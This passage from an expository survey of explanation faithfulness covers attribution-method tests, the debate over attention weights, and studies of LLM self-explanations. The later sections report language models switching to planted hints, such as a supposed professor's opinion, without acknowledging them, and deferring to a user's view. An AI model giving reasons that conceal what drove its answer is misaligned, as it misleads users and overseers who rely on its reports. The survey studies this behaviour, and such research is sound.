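The boiler alarm from earlier sections, with its two neurons, violates all three assumptions. A different network could compute

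$$y = 2\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 - x_2)$$

and give the same output for every pair of readings with only one neuron and a direct connection. A correct description of the neurons would differ between the two networks, so it would fail a test based on the model assumption. The prediction assumption fails where the readings are almost equal. Going from 70.1 and 70 to 70 and 70.1 leaves the output at 0.1 but swaps the signs of the gradient, which is right both times. As for linearity, a reading of 73 contributes nothing in particular until one knows the other reading.

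These tests are still useful, but a method may fail one either because it is unfaithful or because the test's assumption is wrong for that network.

### Deleting the marked words

The most common tests rely on the linearity assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg credit Yu and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues with two measures that formalise them. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the marked words. Then

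$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the marked words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence when the important words are gone. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the important words should be enough on their own.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 that the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" is positive, and an explanation marks "superb" as important. The probability is 0.55 without that word and 0.80 with only that word. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both support the explanation.

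Texts where these numbers are misleading are easy to find. If the review also called the acting "wonderful", deleting "superb" might lower the probability by only 0.02, even if the model used both words. In "not bad at all", the word "bad" is part of the reason the text is positive, but on its own it would make the model predict the opposite. An explanation can also get a perfect sufficiency of zero by marking the entire text, so comparing methods only makes sense if each one marks the same number of words.

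Researchers do much the same with images, where they call deletion "pixel flipping". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes the reverse test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in order of their scores. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should recover quickly.

These measures concern which inputs the model uses, which can differ from the inputs that carry information about the correct answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that pixel flipping gives importance to suppressor variables, which are inputs that are unrelated to the answer but help the model cancel noise.

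### Why deletion misleads, and what retraining changes

A network learns from complete texts and images, so it may behave arbitrarily when parts of them are removed. Suppose two boiler thermometers both read 70, so the network's output, the difference between them, is 0. If a tester "removes" the second reading by setting it to zero, the output jumps to 70 and the alarm sounds. The second thermometer then looks very important, but the tester has only learned how the network reacts when two thermometers in the same boiler room disagree by 70 degrees.

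Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of unaltered images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held most of the information, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because they were unlike the images it was trained on.

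The method they built on this finding, remove-and-retrain, first uses an attribution method to score every pixel of every image in the training and test sets. The researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. They then train five new networks on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method was at finding the informative pixels.

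They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and used the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so this completely wrong ranking would have passed the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy began to fall only after all 12 useless inputs, 75% of the total, had been removed.

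Hooker and colleagues tested three basic attribution methods, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the layers. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. On all three image collections and at every level of deletion, removing the pixels these methods chose lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. A simple edge filter that doesn't use the network did at least as well as these methods. Averaging the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, a technique called SmoothGrad, did not help. But squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, gave results far better than random.

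Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that, because of retraining, the network they test is no longer the one they explained. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them, and a faithful map would mark the grass. Once the grass is removed from the images, a new network learns the shape of a cow and does almost as well, so the faithful map gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats remove-and-retrain as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than those of any particular model.

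*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) raises a stronger objection by proving that a map can score better after losing all its information about the network. Its example has two fair coins, and the correct label is the result of the first. Suppose an attribution method marks one coin or the other, depending on the network. When it marks the second coin, that coin is removed, and a new network can still predict the label perfectly from the first. A map that always marks the first coin reveals nothing about the original network, but it gets a better score because the new network can only guess once that coin is removed.

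Song and colleagues found a similar effect in bird photographs. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from each image, retrained networks still reached 62% accuracy. When they removed one random rectangle covering 90% of the image, accuracy was 5%. Neither choice of pixels depends on any network, but the bird stays recognisable only when the removed pixels are scattered. Blurring an attribution map makes its marked regions more compact, so it should raise the map's score. It did in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a 2022 variant of the test that removes the pixels differently.

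This casts some doubt on the methods that did best in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the squared and variance-based maps tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. It is hard to say how much of the advantage came from reflecting the network more accurately and how much from the shape of the removed regions.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

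Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a different approach. Instead of damaging the image, they damaged the network. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is gone. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
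3. Continue down through the layers until the whole network is random, computing a new map each time.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. This network's maps should look different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

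The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network, and this may be why people found them attractive.

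Integrated gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input both gave mixed results. In the maps for a picture of a bird, the bird was still visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores had changed so much that the correlation with the original signed scores was close to zero. The bird stayed visible because of the multiplication by the input. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of an object on a black background always shows.

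Later researchers agreed that an explanation should depend on the network but questioned what the test can prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that in the standard image collections the object is often the only thing in the picture. A trained network and a random one may then both respond to it, in which case similar maps are correct. They designed tasks that ruled this out. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the espresso. But the plain gradient also passed, so the test no longer separated the two methods on these tasks.

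*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found a more basic flaw. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, depends partly on whether the pixels of two images vary together, and those of two pure noise maps do not. The check rewards low similarity, so a method that drew fresh noise for each network would get an almost perfect score while explaining nothing. Gradient maps of deep networks are rather noisy, which helps them pass.

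Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same in the randomisation test, because randomising the last layers leaves the early ones intact. For example, if the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so the lake should stay unmarked. Many networks also have connections that skip a layer, so randomising that layer may change the outputs very little. When they tested maps by covering up parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

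*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes. One averages the maps over many slightly altered inputs, which reduces the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

The test is still in use in 2026, usually with reservations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it but leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. The choice of similarity measure remains a serious problem. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, the maps that a method called SplitLRP produced before and after the last three layers were randomised had a rank correlation of about 1.00, which suggests that nothing changed, but an SSIM of only about 0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for a network with a built-in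 explanation. After randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means identical up to scale, but the two maps shared only about 11% of their most important patches, compared with 10% expected by chance.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. The findings of Binder and colleagues are a reason for caution about calling them necessary, because a faithful method can score poorly if the random network still does much of what the original did.

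### The dispute over attention weights

Some language networks seem to come with an explanation already inside. In an attention layer, the network gives each word $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and combines its internal representations $h_t$ of the words into an average:

$$h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The prediction depends on this average, so it was natural to show users the weights as a heatmap of the words that mattered. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined this practice using networks that read a text in both directions before applying attention.

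They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, but the agreement was weak. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65. A likely reason for the gap is that the first network's representation of each word already contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on "was" may reflect information from "waste".

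Jain and Wallace also tried to change the attention weights without changing the output. For one negative review, the network put most of its attention on "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that a heatmap of the original weights would mislead people about why the network classified the review as negative.

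Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each review, so no trained network had produced those alternatives. An average review has almost 180 words and the network predicts only one number, so it is hardly surprising that many weightings give the same result. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

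In their own tests, they first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. When they forced every word to have the same weight, performance on two sets of news articles barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, where 1 is perfect). Being able to shuffle the weights therefore means little for such tasks. Next, they gave the attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights, so the original weights evidently contained useful information about the words.

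Finally, they trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original, but with attention weights as different from the original's as possible. They succeeded, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. When they gave these alternative weights to the simple network, its score on film reviews fell to 0.700, but on one medical task it did as well as with the original weights.

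Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, which holds that there should be only one explanation for a given input and output. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, under which a counterexample has to be a whole model that someone could train. Neither side could therefore settle the dispute by running more of its own experiments. By a strict standard of faithfulness, even Wiegreffe and Pinter's results count against attention, because they built networks with matching predictions and different attention weights. Their results show that attention can still be informative when it is unfaithful by that standard.

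The answer may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method of training alternative networks on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce different attention weights. All these experiments used networks far smaller than current language models. Researchers still use attention to score words, though, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* mentions recent work that adapts such attribution methods to models that generate text.

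### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods are likely to give different explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. This figure doesn't measure how often any two methods disagree, which depends on the methods and the network.

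Some disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. Integrated gradients compares the input $x$ with a reference input $b$ and gives feature $j$ the score

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages a feature's gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change. For the boiler alarm at readings of 73 and 70, the plain gradient is +1 and −1, so both thermometers seem equally important. With a reference of 70 for both thermometers, integrated gradients gives scores of 3 and 0, so the first thermometer gets all the credit. With a reference of zero for both, the scores are 73 and −70.

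These explanations are all correct, but they describe different things. The gradient describes how a small change to the input would affect the output. Integrated gradients divides the difference between this output and another one among the inputs, and the division depends on which other output the user has in mind. A user who sees only a heatmap, and isn't told what it measures, can't choose between the explanations.

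People often choose an attribution method for convenience. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 71% had used attribution, and together they used 16 techniques. Roughly half said they picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because it had rigorous research behind it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so their explanations still need to be tested against the network's behaviour.

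### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions, a large class of popular methods can be no better than guessing. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the other features. Both methods have two properties that their users regard as advantages. They are *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs:

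$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

They are also *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer about the model near a particular input. For example, would a slightly higher credit score raise this applicant's chance of a loan or lower it? Let $a$ be the probability that the user correctly answers "raise", in the least favourable case among all models where that is true. Let $b$ be the same for "lower". If the user relies only on a complete and linear attribution, then

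$$a + b \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

The theorem applies under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about. Second, the possible models must include functions that behave in any given way near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet the second condition. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply, and the attribution gives the right answer.

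A model with one feature illustrates why the theorem is true. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the model's output at the applicant's value minus its output at the reference value. If the model predicts a 0.5 chance of approval at a credit score of 600 and a 0.1 chance at the reference score, the attribution is 0.4. This is true whether the chance of approval is rising or falling at 600, because the attribution depends only on the outputs at those two scores. With more features, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, one can change the model far from the input so that it has both.

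A score of zero therefore does not mean that a feature has no effect. In the boiler alarm example, integrated gradients assigned 0 to a thermometer even though every degree matters. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on clinical trials that inferred from scores near zero that some admission criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit for patients.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that attributions can fail outside the theorem's worst case. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time, under mild conditions on the reference inputs. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with how the networks responded when one feature changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at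 finding the right direction of change and at detecting whether a feature mattered locally. Simpler methods such as the gradient and LIME could do better on tabular data, but none of the methods clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem doesn't invalidate SHAP or integrated gradients as ways to divide up the difference between a model's output and a reference output. But people are wrong to read the results as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed. To make such predictions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much cruder method of repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model. This can outperform the more sophisticated methods when the user can specify the question precisely.

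### Degrees of faithfulness

By 2020, many papers had proved that particular explanation methods were unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive. Like Rudin, they held that an explanation simpler than the network is bound to be wrong for some inputs. If a single counterexample is enough to make a method unfaithful, every method fails, and the test doesn't help users choose between them.

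They proposed asking to what degree an explanation is faithful. This could vary with the model and the task, so a method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. It could also vary with the input. A method with known failures might still be reliable for a certain kind of loan application, if someone can identify that kind with some confidence. They left it to others to define these degrees of faithfulness.

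Researchers have since produced many measurements of faithfulness but few definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to check 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample. About 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% included a study with users. Only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation metrics, lists the weight-randomisation test under fidelity, as number 34 in its catalogue.

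Newer work treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, measures it separately from plausibility and usefulness, and concludes that no single metric is enough for all tasks. Sun also compares kinds of highlighting that relax the assumption that inputs are independent. In fact-checking, for example, the name "Rodney" in a claim may matter only because the same name occurs in the evidence. An explanation can score the pair of words, or a pair of longer phrases, instead of scoring each word separately.

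There is still no way to say when an explanation is faithful *enough*, although this is the part of the proposal that would help users most. A comprehensiveness of 0.35 is better than 0.20 on the same text, but a bank cannot decide from either number whether it can give the explanation to a customer. Of the 34 people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it because the explanation matched their expectations, which is a test of plausibility.

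## Faithfulness of explanations that language models give of themselves

A language model might label a film review positive and explain that the word "joy" shows the reviewer's enthusiasm. Researchers can't check this explanation directly against the billions of multiplications that produced the label, so they change the input or the explanation and observe what happens to the answer.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

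Some self-explanations are intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, that the model writes before its answer. A language model computes each token from all the tokens before it, so these steps can influence the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, usually in a separate text before the reply.

Other self-explanations are justifications that the model writes after its answer, so they cannot have influenced it, though they may still identify its real causes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that even asking for a justification can change a model's answer.

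A language model writes an explanation of its answer as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. Training favours coherent and helpful text, which need not match the calculation behind the answer. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, though their aim was to produce worked examples for prompts. Where a model had answered a question wrongly, they gave it the correct answer and had it write a step-by-step explanation of that answer. A model can therefore give reasons for an answer it did not choose, so fluent reasons are not evidence that the model used them to reach its answer.

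### Planting a hint

The most common test adds something to the input that is known to influence the model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased prompts by putting the right answers in a pattern of positions or by adding suggestions from supposed experts. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the bias.

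In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones.

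Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

For example, a model might answer B to a chemistry question, but answer D when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model precedes this second answer with a paragraph about reaction rates that never mentions the professor, the case counts as unfaithful. The case would be excluded if the model had stayed with B, changed to C, or answered D without the hint, because there would be no sign that the hint had affected its answer and so nothing for it to disclose.

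There were 35,856 questions with hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and in 7,161 of these a judge (another language model) found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276} = 69.7\%$$

Dividing by all 35,856 questions would have given 20%, a much worse figure, simply because most hints did not work.

The rate at which models acknowledged influential hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with their size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that came from unauthorised access to an answer key, but only 35.5% of those that presented the answer as one the model had given before.

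DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that this may be because the hints were more explicit, the judge's criterion was broader and the model had possibly been updated. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. A second procedure accepted any chain of thought with certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% under this procedure and 53.9% under the first judge. A chain of thought can contain the word "professor" without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A rate from this test therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

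A model's reply often omits things that the model wrote in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the reply did not, while in 0.5% only the reply referred to it. These figures are keyword counts, so they do not show that the models concealed anything, but a user who read only the replies would have missed most of the references.

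The basic test has two further weaknesses. A model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score, and a single changed answer may be due to chance. To reduce the effect of chance, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, had each model answer four more times without the hint. They counted the hint as influential if the model gave the hinted answer with it but at most once in four tries without it. They also penalised models for crediting non-influential hints, by using balanced accuracy as the score. This is the average of the share of influential hints that the model credits and the share of non-influential hints that it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.50.

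Eleven leading models answered factual questions that came with a user's suggestion, and each was asked to end its reply by naming whatever it had relied on. Nine models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53. No model scored above 0.66.

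### Altering the written reasoning

Planting a hint in the prompt tests whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer. Other experiments test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by altering the chain of thought, for example by inserting a mistake, and then letting the model continue to an answer.

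Suppose a researcher asks a model how many working pens are in 12 boxes of 8 if 5 of the pens are broken. The model writes "12 × 8 = 96" and "96 − 5 = 91". The researcher changes the first result to 86, deletes everything after it and lets the model finish. If the model now answers 81, its answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 91, it may have ignored the step or corrected the error.

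Researchers can also cut a model's reasoning short and ask for its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models needed relatively little of their reasoning to reach the same answer they gave with all of it. When the researchers instead inserted errors into the reasoning, models that had first split the question into smaller ones changed their answers much more often than models that had written an ordinary chain of thought.

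Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss. The 2023 experiments showed no sign that such information contributed much to the models' accuracy.

A model's written reasoning may be true even if changing it leaves the answer the same. On an easy question, a network may calculate the answer before it writes anything and then write down steps that match the calculation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the explanation, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation reflects how the model decided. A justification written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

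### Asking for a counterfactual

When a self-explanation is a counterfactual, researchers can test it by giving the edited text back to the model, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. To get the opposite label with a small edit, a model might change the review "A joy from start to finish" to "A chore from start to finish". If it still labels the new review positive, it has failed to identify a change that matters to its own decision. The score for $N$ texts is the flip rate:

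$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the label for the original text, $f(x_i')$ is the label for the edited text, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels differ.

The study tested ten models with between one billion and more than 70 billion weights, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the second may or may not follow from the first. The flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing made its explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked as evidence, but it tended to make them less faithful, because the flip rate fell.

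A high flip rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may appear. Rewriting the entire review would change the label, so the researchers measured how close each edit stayed to the original. Any competent reader can also turn a positive review into a negative one without knowing anything about the model. Larger models may do better partly because they write clearer negative reviews and classify them more reliably.

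### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Researchers can check whether a model's explanation was right by comparing the model's behaviour on two versions of an input. This lets them generate training data without human labels, as several groups did in 2026.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a second model read the first model's chain of thought and predict its answer to a changed question, such as the same question with a hint removed. They rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions and had the model rewrite reasoning that did not. After training, a model judging whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut still deferred to the user's view, but it now disclosed this in its reasoning. It wrote that it would normally say yes but would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

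Cheah and colleagues inserted a word or suggestion into a question, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed its answer, and for leaving it out otherwise. Zhou and colleagues left the model's reasoning and answer unchanged and corrected only its closing statement about what it had relied on.

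| Work | Gain in the main setting | Harder or unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts | About 35 points in detecting a hint's influence from the reasoning | About 2 points in predicting answers to varied related questions, after separate training; from 53 to 57 for hints *against* an answer |
| Cheah and colleagues | Correlation between influence and mention rose from near 0 to 0.40–0.66 | Up to 0.69 on new sets of questions, but only 0.18 for one model on the other kind of insertion |
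| Zhou and colleagues | Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 | Partial transfer to new kinds of information |

The gains are large where the researchers knew the possible cause in advance and much smaller elsewhere. The 35-point gain is in detecting hints, while the 2-point gain is in the accuracy of predictions, which was already fairly high, so the two can't be compared directly. The 2-point gain is still modest, and on two of the four sets of questions it came from more predictable answers instead of better reasoning. Results also depend on which sources of influence the training covers. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on users' suggestions, it became worse at crediting other sources, such as search results.

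Detecting an influence and disclosing it also seem to be separate skills. Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned this well, but their explanations often still said that the word had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50, no better than chance, in the final reply. Only training on the reply itself fixed this, and even then one of their models was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, mostly because it confused agreeing with a source with depending on it.

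The correlations that Cheah and colleagues report may be somewhat too high. Before training, they determined which insertions were influential, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from answers that drifted towards the old labels.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on planted hints. They had an AI agent search responses to real users' prompts for odd behaviour and run experiments to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. Training models to predict the effects of such edits also improved their predictions about planted hints, which they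 had not seen in training. Training them to give open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to people, had weaker and mixed results.

General claims that a model makes about its own behavior can also be tested for faithfulness. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats a model's statement that it refuses discriminatory requests as faithful only if the model refuses such requests when it receives them.

### Does silence about a hint prove unfaithfulness?

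*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A few sentences cannot describe everything that happens in a large network, so the steps a model writes may be accurate even if they leave out the hint.

Chains of thought that fail the hint test can still influence the answer, even though they do not mention the hint. When such chains of thought were each replaced with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and for one small Llama model the share reached 60%.

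They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question $x$ and a chain of thought $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

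Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with the hint but the old reasoning, and 0.35 with the new reasoning but no hint. The direct effect is 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10) and the indirect effect is 0.25 (0.35 − 0.10). With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning did influence the models' answers.

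Their remaining argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and found that one Gemma model had a chance of almost 0.9 of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. From this they conclude that much of the silence is incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint at random in 13% of its responses would do about as well:

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

They reply that random mentions would not explain why the chance barely rose for some other hints, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. But a very low rate of mention would explain it. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 1.6%. A user also normally sees only one response. The language model they used to detect mentions did so poorly, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated the three-dots test on cases without any of the hint's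 words and reached the same conclusion, but the results for repeated sampling still depend on that model.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes how a hint might influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The hint could cause one plainly illogical step, or a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. In the second case, each sentence could have contributed to the answer, but a reader could not see why they all favor the same one. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint does not make the written steps false. But if a model refuses a loan because of a colleague's note and its reasoning mentions only income, the applicant has not learned why the loan was refused, however much the sentences about income influenced the decision.

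### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues object more broadly that current tests of faithfulness rely on the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and that language models violate all of them. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer when a comma is removed, or ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

Repeated sampling largely solves the first problem. A fall from 26 errors in 30 responses to 1 in 30, as with the renamed parameters, is very unlikely to be chance. The comma is harder to deal with because it may really have caused the answer, yet nobody would want an explanation that lists punctuation. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out behaviour that shifted with trivial rewording, which makes their test more reliable but means it doesn't cover explanations in those cases.

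The third problem is partly a reason to test explanations. If a model says it relied on the word "superb" but gives the same answer when the word is removed, its explanation may be false. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this interpretation. Their concern that edited texts can be unnatural is more serious, because a model may react to the strangeness of a text instead of its content.

Some researchers recommend judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions, for example by presenting arguments that a doctor can weigh. But these researchers also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

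### Predicting behaviour from self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids both planted hints and artificial edits. It takes two similar cases from a real dataset, such as two patients who differ in age and cholesterol. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the first model's answer for one patient and guesses its answer for the other, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

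$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

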